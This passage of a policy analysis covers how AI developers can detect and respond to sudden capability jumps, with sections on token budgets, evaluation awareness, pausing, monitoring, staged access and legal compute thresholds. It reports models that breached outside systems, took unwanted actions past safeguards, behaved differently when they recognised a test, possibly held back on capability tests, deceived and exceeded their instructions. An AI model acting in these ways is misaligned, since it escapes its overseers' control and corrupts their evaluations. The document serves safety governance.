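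Outside commentators have suggested other explanations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes the gap to Mythos Preview's greater size and says Anthropic probably evaluated it after a longer delay than other models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, acknowledges that the model might be an outlier. If size was the cause, training compute probably rose too. Anthropic has not attributed the jump to a new architecture, so the case shows how to detect a jump but is not evidence of one at the same training compute.

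Size may not be the only explanation. Opus 5 was the first Opus model to reach the higher line, and according to Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 5*, it costs half as much to use as the Mythos model it matches. However, price is only a rough guide to size.

The general index also understated the change in one dangerous field, cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend, though *How good is Mythos?* finds some cyber results compatible with either an on-trend model or one several months ahead. In May, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.8 on a reduced set of benchmarks and found a gap of only 2.8 points on the general index. But in a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit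 in 70.8% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

### How much computation the test allows

A score also depends on how many tokens a model may use before the test stops. In *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, about 8% of the tasks in a suite of narrow cyber challenges were solved only when models had a budget of at least 10 million tokens. One simulated attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

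AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a small budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. With 2.5 million tokens per task, it estimated that the best models complete cyber tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, that length rose to about 14 hours.

Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that task length doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, task length would double in about three months. A developer that keeps the small budget can therefore underestimate both a new model's ability and its lead over older models.

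Raising the budget only for the new model creates the opposite error, an apparent jump in capability caused by the test. The developer should run both the new model and the last fully evaluated model at a fixed small budget and at a much larger one. AISI recommends that evaluations report capability as a curve over the budget, especially if performance is still rising when the test ends. A framework that sets its alarm at a certain score should also state the budget, since the score means little without it. Extra tokens do not help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

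### Why scores mislead

Saturated tests are the most obvious problem. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were already too easy for Mythos Preview. By July, Opus 5 had passed the highest human thresholds on all but two tasks in the company's automated research suite, and Anthropic no longer treated the suite as evidence that a model was below its risk thresholds. It did not run the suite for Mythos 5.1. Outside testers have the same difficulty. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

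Anthropic now judges whether its models can automate research mainly by what staff observe when they use them. Mowshowitz complained in July that the company was going on "vibes", and in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) accuses it of gaslighting readers on the subject. Anthropic has built at least one harder test, CoBench, which gives a model a copy of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

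Changes to the index can hide a real gain or create a false one. Anthropic refits every score whenever it adds models, and Opus 5's score fell from 162.1 in July to 160.73 in September even though the model hadn't changed. Mythos 5.1 appears no better than Opus 5 when compared with the July score, but it is 1.25 points ahead when both models' September scores are used. The monitor should recalculate the old model's score each time, using the same benchmarks as for the new model.

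Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. A bug had limited some of Anthropic's models to 200,000 tokens of working context when they could handle a million, and Anthropic had to rerun tests on Opus 4.6. Removing safeguards before a test may also weaken a model's performance. Anthropic suspected that some scientific weaknesses were more pronounced in the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 than in the normal version, so it was less confident in its biological and chemical assessment.

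A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic saw more reasoning about graders during the training of Opus 4.8 than in earlier models, and more remarks during testing that the model might be under evaluation. In response, the company built its alignment tests from real coding sessions, and the model could not reliably tell these tests apart from ordinary use. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to make tests seem more real, deception and cooperation with misuse rose modestly. These tests measured behaviour, but a model that recognises a capability test could similarly hold back, and its score would then understate its capability.

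### What monitoring adds and costs

In the 100-day run, tracking loss triggers an alarm by day 10, while a six-month testing interval ends on day 150. The earlier warning matters most for thresholds that require safeguards during development, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level. Monitoring also covers the weeks of reinforcement learning.

An alarm is still only a reason to look more closely. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had almost identical index scores in July. But when Anthropic asked each to run a 24-hour protein design project, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while an early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another because it got stuck checking its own work. The trial was very small, but it shows how models with similar scores may differ on the long, open-ended work that some capability thresholds describe.

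Another reason monitoring cannot replace full evaluations is that some of its indicators are slow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ongoing monitoring of research abilities among the company's main protections against the risks of automated research. In September, the company acknowledged that its measures of research acceleration lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent speedup.

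The compute needed for testing depends mostly on the token budget. One attempt at each of the 78 narrow cyber tasks in AISI's analysis uses up to 195 million tokens in total at the smaller budget and 3.9 billion at the larger, twenty times as many. A developer can save most of this compute by running the smaller budget weekly and the larger one monthly, or by extending only the attempts that fail.

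Staff time is harder to reduce, because people have to write new tasks as old ones saturate, read suspicious transcripts and follow up false alarms. Frequent testing also makes the tests less reliable. Engineers who see the monitor's scores every week will tend to keep changes that raise them, even unintentionally, and the scores will then rise faster than the underlying ability. The developer should keep a reserve of tasks that the training team never sees and use it to check any highly unexpected result.

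## What to do when a jump is found

Once a repeat test has confirmed a surprising result, the developer has a model whose abilities nobody has properly measured and which staff may already be using. It has to act before it knows whether the model is dangerous, because a full evaluation takes weeks. A sensible order is:

1. Stop widening access, so that no new staff, customers or automated systems start using the model.
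2. Secure the weights, including every checkpoint and copy.
3. Run the full evaluation.
4. Assume that the model has crossed the capability threshold if the evaluation cannot rule it out.
5. Put interim safeguards in place until the permanent ones are ready.
6. Decide whether training continues, and under what conditions.
7. Tell everyone who must know, starting on the first day with the people who can order a stop.

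The developer should restrict access and secure the weights within about a day. These steps come first mainly because the developer can restore access within minutes if the alarm proves false, but cannot recover stolen weights. The later steps can overlap and take longer.

These policies have long called for developers to be ready to stop. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in 2023, advised developers to set safeguards for each risk threshold in advance and to be prepared to pause if those safeguards were not in place. METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of company frameworks.

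### OpenAI's Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI spent a few days evaluating Astra, an unreleased model, and found large advances in cybersecurity and autonomous coding. It concluded overnight that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, and announced this on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High", the level below.

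OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It better protected the model's weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

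On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI trained and tested at smaller scale, and a significant number of Astra workloads had not restarted. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to Astra and to a July incident in which a different unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the delay Astra alone would have caused.

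OpenAI has not published the cause of Astra's capability gain, and neither August announcement attributes it to a new architecture, better post-training or a larger run. Astra is therefore evidence about how a company responds to a sudden gain, but not about jumps at the same training compute.

The cause of the jump still matters to the developer. If one method produced the gain, every other run that uses it may show the same gain, including runs whose forecasts assumed the old method. The developer should list those runs on the first day and apply the same restrictions to them until it has tested them.

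### Stopping quickly

In a later incident at OpenAI, most of the delay came after the problem was detected. On September 20, monitors detected within 15 minutes that a research model had gained limited internet access, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. These timings come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safeguards. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

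By November, OpenAI had a central system called Control Room that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. It works whether or not the researcher's own program includes a way to stop. If Control Room fails, output from the most capable research models stops too. A developer that relies on each team to shut down its own jobs will take much longer, especially at night.

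Someone also needs the authority to give the instruction. OpenAI's August rule for monitoring alerts is a good example. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Without such a default, the activity continues while people disagree about the alert.

The authority should belong to a named role with a deputy, so that it survives a reorganisation. Constantin reports that OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for its Preparedness Framework in July, weeks before the Astra finding. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving training decisions. Anthropic also promised to rehearse three emergencies: a training pause after a model reached a threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and a serious failure of a deployed model's safeguards.

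### What the full evaluation must settle

After an ordinary improvement, evaluators mainly need to know whether the model has reached the next capability threshold, but a tenfold jump may take it past two. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed a model to move up two levels of safeguards at once. Whenever Anthropic strengthened a model's safeguards, it also had to run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need the level after that. Developers tend to have few tests for higher levels, so evaluators may have to write new ones while the model's release is on hold.

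If the results are unclear, the developer should assume that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI did this with Astra, and Anthropic's earlier policy required it. The drawback, which Anthropic acknowledged, is that a developer may apply strong safeguards for a long time to a model that nobody has shown to be close to the threshold. But without the rule, developers would be more likely to continue as normal when their tests are weak, and tests are weakest just after a jump.

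The deadline matters as much as the standard of proof. Anthropic's old and new policies both set a deadline of about a month, but they require different things by then.

| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When the period starts | When a model becomes "notably more capable" | When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds |
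| Length | Ideally about a month | 30 days |
| What is due | Testing and a decision about the threshold | A published analysis of the risks |
| Effect on training | A pause at equal effective compute if security is inadequate | No unconditional pause |

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet its deadline while staff use the model for all 30 days. But the new rule gives outsiders an analysis to examine, whereas the old one let the company decide in private and publish less. A developer can combine the best part of each rule by deciding on safeguards within a month of the alarm and publishing its reasons within another month.

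### Why slow safeguards are the constraint

Some safeguards take hours or days to put in place. Engineers can block certain answers, make automated monitoring more sensitive, or send requests in a dangerous field to an older model. Protecting model weights against skilled thieves takes far longer, because the developer has to rebuild its access controls, check its suppliers, change how it buys hardware and then have outsiders test the result. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected protection against criminals and other non-state groups to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

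More dangerous models need even stronger protection. For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, version 3.4 recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly level 4 security on a scale from the research organisation RAND, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get hold of the models. Anthropic also plans "moonshot" security research projects, which suggests that some necessary methods do not exist yet.

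During steady progress, a developer can anticipate a threshold and build these safeguards in time. A jump removes that warning, but the safeguards still take as long to build. Suppose a developer expects to reach a threshold in 12 months, needs nine months to build the required security, and plans to start in three. Then a new architecture brings a tenfold gain in effective compute. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, that gain equals about 12.6 months of progress (log 10 / log 9 = 1.05 years). The model is therefore already at the threshold, nine months before the security can be ready. If small trials had revealed the jump four months earlier and the developer had started work then, the gap would be five months.

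Safeguards assigned according to a model's expected abilities have the same weakness. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model involved in the July breach because it had underestimated what the model could do. A developer should therefore apply safeguards that are easy to run, such as monitoring, to every large model from the start, and use expected abilities only to decide which models need the more demanding ones.

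Astra fits this pattern. The evaluation that caused concern took days. But eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI was still moving research work into environments that met the new standard, even though it had begun tightening security after the July breach. OpenAI said meeting the standard had brought "great cost and delays", and its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was still very far from normal operation. A developer could shorten this stage by keeping ready one secure environment that meets the standard for the next threshold and is large enough to hold and test a new model.

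### Interim safeguards

An interim safeguard is a quicker or simpler measure that protects against the same danger until the permanent one is ready. In version 2.2, Anthropic gave the example of storing the weights in an isolated network used for nothing else. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve such measures, but had to share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

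Isolating a model is quick because researchers give up many of the tools and services they normally use with it. Tasks that need those tools and services have to stop, so isolation is suitable for a few weeks of evaluation but difficult to sustain through nine months of research.

Monitoring lets more work continue but requires extra computation. OpenAI estimated in August that its new system added roughly 20% to the computation used to run the models it monitored, though the figure varied widely between workloads. Monitoring is also a weaker safeguard than isolation, because it often detects an action only after the model has begun it, and someone must then stop it in time. It also can't prevent someone who has already stolen the weights from using them.

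Version 2.2 requires interim measures to be as strong as the permanent ones. This is hard to achieve quickly, because the developer has to show that a new measure works before relying on it. If it can't, it should withdraw the model from use. The last resort in version 2.2 is to delete the weights, which is drastic for a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so the developer should decide in advance who can order it. Keeping an encrypted copy offline would preserve most of the model's value, but no one person should be able to unlock it.

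### Whether training should continue

Whether the developer can safely continue depends on what could go wrong during training. If the main danger is that outsiders misuse the model, the developer can continue once the weights are secure, because outsiders can't use an unfinished model unless they steal it. Following this reasoning, Anthropic would continue training under Version 2.2 once it met the security standard, even if it had not yet met the deployment standard. If the danger is that the model itself takes harmful actions during training, the developer also needs isolation and monitoring that it has tested against a model this capable.

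In the earlier example of a 100-day run with a tenfold multiplier, the new model would match the previous model's effective compute on day 10. If Anthropic could not yet secure the previous model, version 2.2 would require it to pause training then. A rule based on raw compute would allow the run to finish.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the framework's first version because a company that stops only after a model becomes Critical has already created a Critical model. He suggested forbidding any further development that could plausibly cross the threshold. A large unexpected gain strengthens this objection, since the model may go from clearly safe to Critical between two tests. But the proposal relies on forecasts, and a developer that applied it strictly would have to stop whenever a forecast had a wide range.

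A pause can be worth its cost even if it only slightly lowers the probability of serious harm. The chips for a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million by the estimate quoted earlier, so leaving them idle for 30 days of a 100-day run would directly cost about $21 million. If continuing for those 30 days could lead to $10 billion of harm through theft or an attack, the pause would be worth $21 million if it lowered the probability of that harm by more than about 0.2%. Delayed revenue could make the true cost ten times higher, raising the threshold to about 2%. The size and probability of the harm are both very uncertain, but a developer that has just failed to rule out a Critical model would struggle to argue that the probability is below 2%.

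False alarms take up little training time. If one occurs every four years and each leads to a month's pause, the developer loses about 2% of its training time. A pause also makes the evaluation more useful. If training continued from day 10 to day 40 while evaluators worked, effective compute would quadruple, and their findings would apply to a much weaker model than the one then in training.

The strongest argument against pausing is that competitors might not pause. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause in February 2026 because, if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still says that it would strongly consider pausing, and it has adopted commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Under one of them, if Anthropic has or will soon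 have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it either has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk or no longer has a significant lead.

A new architecture known to only one company may create this situation. A tenfold gain equals about a year of ordinary progress, so even after a nine-month pause the developer would be more than three months ahead of its own earlier schedule. Its competitors would catch up only if they had or found a similar method. The requirement for "clear evidence" is difficult to meet because companies publish little about their methods and several may discover the same one at about the same time. The commitment also would not cover a sudden gain confined to biology or cybersecurity, because Anthropic defines "highly capable" by its threshold for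 automated AI research.

A developer can usually pause some work and continue the rest. OpenAI held back its largest run, allowed workloads that met the new standard to continue, and moved safety and alignment research to the secure environments first. Small runs let engineers test their monitoring and isolation using little compute. If the gain grows with scale, however, small runs are a poor guide to the large model's abilities, so good results from them should not be enough to restart the large run. The most defensible default is to pause the run that produced the jump until the weights are secure and the evaluation is complete, while continuing work on weaker models.

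### Restoring access in stages

A model can pass its evaluation and still cause trouble in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. After its usual pre-deployment tests, OpenAI gave a limited group of staff monitored access. In use, the model took unwanted actions of kinds the tests had not covered, and the company paused access.

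OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further, and began to monitor whole sessions instead of single actions. It also gave users more control over long sessions. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. By July 20, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

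The company discovered the gap in its tests itself, but only because it had limited access at first and could still withdraw the model. If all staff had received access on the first day, the same gap would have exposed far more systems. After a jump, a developer should expect such gaps because it designed its tests for weaker models.

OpenAI described a more formal version of this approach on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

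| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection | Before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of the model's behaviour and of whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Staff use | Employees, with access to the internet and company systems | Alignment, automated filters and monitoring | Further safety tests, a review of alerts from staff use, and outside testing of the most capable models |
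| Release | The public and customers | Alignment, automated filters and investigation of misuse | |

Reviews of this kind suit a capability jump at the same training compute, because a model has to pass them regardless of how it was developed. The review before staff use is the most valuable, since many frameworks focus on public release. But the reviews do not cover the research stage, where a large gain first appears. The safety documentation for reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI proposed in September would cover part of that stage.

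Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls it an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching their rigour will be difficult for AI, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. After a jump, the developer should check which parts of the argument depend on evidence from the previous model. A claim that the model is too weak to cause harm needs replacing immediately, while a claim about the strength of the isolation may remain usable if engineers retest the isolation with the new model.

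These reviews can stop a release. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions, so the problem was alignment rather than a newly discovered capability.

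### Who must know

Inside the company, the person in charge of the framework, the security team and the leaders of any run that uses the same method need to hear of the alarm within hours. The board should hear before the company decides to continue, so that the board can still object. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions, according to 日本時事新聞.

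Governments may need time to prepare defences, particularly against cyberattacks. In August, OpenAI planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra, and to advise outside testers on security for the riskier evaluations. Testers need that advice before they receive the model, because each new copy or connection gives someone another way to steal or misuse it.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Notifying a government early would at least let someone without a commercial interest question the decision, though officials can do little unless they have the expertise and legal power to act.

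Public disclosure is harder when a new method caused the jump, because describing the method would help competitors reproduce it, including those with weaker safeguards. The developer can publish the size of the gain, the threshold concerned and the measures it has taken, while keeping the method confidential. OpenAI's August 7 announcement roughly followed this pattern and came within a day of the company's conclusion. The developer should still tell regulators in confidence whether the gain came from a bigger run or a better method. If it was a better method, other developers may soon gain the same abilities without a larger training run that could serve as a warning.

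## Capable models below a legal compute threshold

A developer can respond to an efficiency jump only if it tests its models. The EU and three US states now have laws that put safety duties on developers of the most advanced models, but they identify these models mainly by raw training compute. After such a jump, a company could train a dangerous model with too little compute for these laws to apply. If it had made no promises of its own, it would have no duty to test that model.

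### What the laws count

| Law | Threshold | Computation counted | Revenue condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | Pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | None |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Above 10^26 | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Over $500 million a year for the main duties |
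| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California |

The EU Act directly requires testing. Heim and Koessler explain that a company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California relies on the developer's own framework, which must describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

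A smaller company that crosses California's compute threshold must publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Unlike a larger one, it doesn't have to write a framework or assess catastrophic risks. A start-up could therefore train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and still have no duty under SB 53 to test it for dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers raised the revenue condition while the bill was in progress to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

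New York rewrote its law in March 2026 to match California's. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original definition covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, along with any model distilled from one of them. The new version drops the cost condition and the distilled models. Removing the cost condition widened the law slightly, since 10^26 operations cost only about $70 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate. The loss of distilled models left a larger gap in the law's coverage, because distillation can pass on much of a large model's ability with little compute.

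Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill also use this definition of a frontier model, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The state definitions count reinforcement learning, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning is over the threshold. But *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that no existing compute threshold creates duties based on inference, so making a model more capable through longer reasoning does not trigger any.

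### Gains of 10 and 30 times

A run of 10^25 FLOP uses a tenth of the compute at which California's law begins to apply. With a multiplier of 10, it matches an older run of 10^26 FLOP, and with a multiplier of 30, it matches one of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The EU threshold would cover that run if it used slightly more than 10^25 FLOP. But with the same multiplier of 30, a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would match an older run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and stay below both thresholds. In general, a new model can match an old 10^26 FLOP run without crossing a threshold T if its multiplier is at least 10^26 / T, which is 10 for the EU threshold.

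Ordinary algorithmic progress has the same effect more slowly. The US government first used the 10^26 figure in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Even at Ho and colleagues' older estimate of about 3x a year, three years of progress would cut the compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek used to train V3.

Large companies can also train highly capable models below the state thresholds, as Anthropic says it did with most of its 2026 Claude models. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover its "frontier models", which the law defines by the compute used for each model. If Anthropic counted compute as the law does, the requirement does not cover most of the 2026 Claude models. Anthropic tests its models under its own policy, but another company in the same position might not.

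### More developers, and stronger leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the largest developers can build more capable models than before.

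Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach with the old method, and three developers adopt a new method that needs a tenth as much compute.

| Developer | Training compute | Effective compute with the new method | Has the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 | Already had it |
| Medium | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | Gains it |
| Small | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | Not yet |

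The medium developer gains the capability without crossing any state threshold. The small developer needs a further 3.3-fold efficiency gain, which would take about six months if efficiency improves tenfold a year. It would then have the capability while using less compute than even the EU threshold. Without the jump, it would have needed a 33-fold gain, or about 18 months of progress, so governments have a year less to prepare.

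The large developer still reaches each new capability first, so Pilz and colleagues want governments to concentrate on the biggest users of compute, at least for a time. Their basic model assumes everyone gets the new method. If only the medium developer had it, its AI model would match the large developer's old one. Pilz and colleagues expect secret methods to favour the leaders, who employ more researchers. That is probably true on average, but Barnett found that about half of past pretraining innovations needed no more than eight modern chips, which suggests there will be exceptions.

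Magic, with its $4 million training run, may be one of these exceptions. At Heim and Koessler's price, that sum buys about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Newer chips provide more compute per dollar, so the run may have crossed the EU threshold, but it was probably well below California's. The low loss Magic reported doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

A company's framework can deal with the performance effect, because the company can test its own improved models, but not with the access effect, because it cannot make other companies test theirs. The leading company can only protect its methods as well as its weights, to slow the spread of the capability, and warn governments about what its tests have found. Pilz and colleagues also suggest using the strongest models for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where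 attack may be much easier than defence.

### Compute as a first filter

In the best-known defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler argue that regulators can check compute early and cheaply but should use it only as a first filter before capability tests. They advise against using effective compute, because there is no standard way to measure it and outsiders would need confidential information to check it.

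The strongest criticism is that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that such thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the limited role they give compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, takes a similar view to theirs, describing a useful threshold as a pragmatic compromise between what matters and what regulators can measure.

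More recent critics have focused on ways around compute thresholds. *Beyond Training* reports four: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute. It calls the existing thresholds "at best partial instruments". The Center for Data Innovation objects that they will also cover too many harmless models. It cites Epoch AI's projections that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

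Heim and Koessler's defence works better against the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models than against the complaint that it misses dangerous ones. If the threshold catches a harmless model, later tests can show that the model is harmless, and the EU Act lets the developer argue this. But there may be no later test to correct the mistake if a dangerous model is missed. Heim and Koessler also expected gradual change, whereas a tenfold jump would give regulators no time to adjust the threshold.

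### Changing the number

Regulators could offset a tenfold gain by lowering the threshold tenfold. The European Commission can change the EU figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the AI Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. California's process is slower. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It stopped taking public comments for the first review on June 1, 2026. If a company announced a new method in February, the next recommendation might be almost a year away, and the legislature would still have to vote on it.

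California's department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, whether outsiders can verify this, and how simple the rule is. Raw compute does well on all three and effective compute does badly, so the department is likely to favour a raw compute threshold even if it recognises the measure's faults.

Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. This threshold would not change if a new architecture made models more capable at the same training compute. It would rise when the largest runs grew, and more of the small, efficient models would then fall below it.

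Lowering the threshold also brings in more companies, many with few resources, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that it eventually becomes impractical. A single A100 chip running for a year at its rated speed performs about 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the California threshold. If efficiency improved tenfold every year, after four years one chip could do in a year the work of an old 10^26 FLOP run. Nobody knows whether progress will continue at that rate, but regulators could not monitor every chip owner.

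### Capability criteria and designation

A law can also cover models based on their capabilities. The EU Act already allows this. Its legal category is models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs in it. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria that include its size, training data and number of users. The EU could therefore regulate an efficient model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The three state laws have no capability-based alternative in their definition of a frontier model.

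Designation works only if the regulator learns about the model. The regulator will probably notice a widely used product, but may not notice a model that a company keeps for its own staff. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That definition would address the danger more directly, but it would depend on capability tests, which come only after training has begun and are easy to weaken.

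A two-step rule would reduce these problems. The law could require light tests of dangerous capabilities for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and impose the full duties only on models that score high enough. An untested model could then match an old 10^26 FLOP run only if its architecture had a multiplier of at least 100. However, many more companies would have to run the light tests, so the regulator would need to supply cheap, standard ones.

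Even this rule would miss some specialised models. SB 53 covers only "foundation models", which must be general in their output and adaptable to many tasks. The 2023 US executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute is a good guide to risk in biology, where the quality of the data matters much more, so a rule for these models may have to specify the dangerous abilities directly.

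### Rules based on the developer

Lawmakers can instead select companies by size and apply the duties to all their advanced models, regardless of training compute. This would close the gap that Anthropic's disclosure revealed. SB 53 does only part of this, because it considers revenue only for companies that have crossed the compute threshold, and its duties cover only their models above that threshold.

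Research spending is a better criterion than revenue for finding companies likely to discover new methods, because a company can spend heavily on research for years before it sells much. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*'s criteria include more than $500 million a year in AI research and development, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 AI staff worldwide. A regulator can check these figures in company accounts, and a jump in training efficiency does not change them.

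Like company frameworks, however, size rules cover the leaders, whose models improve through the performance effect, but miss the small companies that gain access to dangerous capabilities later. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

California officials have since proposed going further. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations are not law. Rules for every company would cover a small developer with an efficient new method, but also thousands of companies whose models pose no serious danger,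 so the state would still need a cheap way to decide which models to test thoroughly.

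## Writing the trigger clause

Once a developer has chosen its measures, it must decide how far its written rule should rely on fixed numbers, such as a fourfold rise in effective compute, and how far on the judgement of the people in charge. Outsiders can check whether a developer kept to a number, but judgement lets staff respond to changes that nobody foresaw when they wrote the rule. Anthropic moved a long way towards judgement when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and people still disagree about whether it was right to.

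### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

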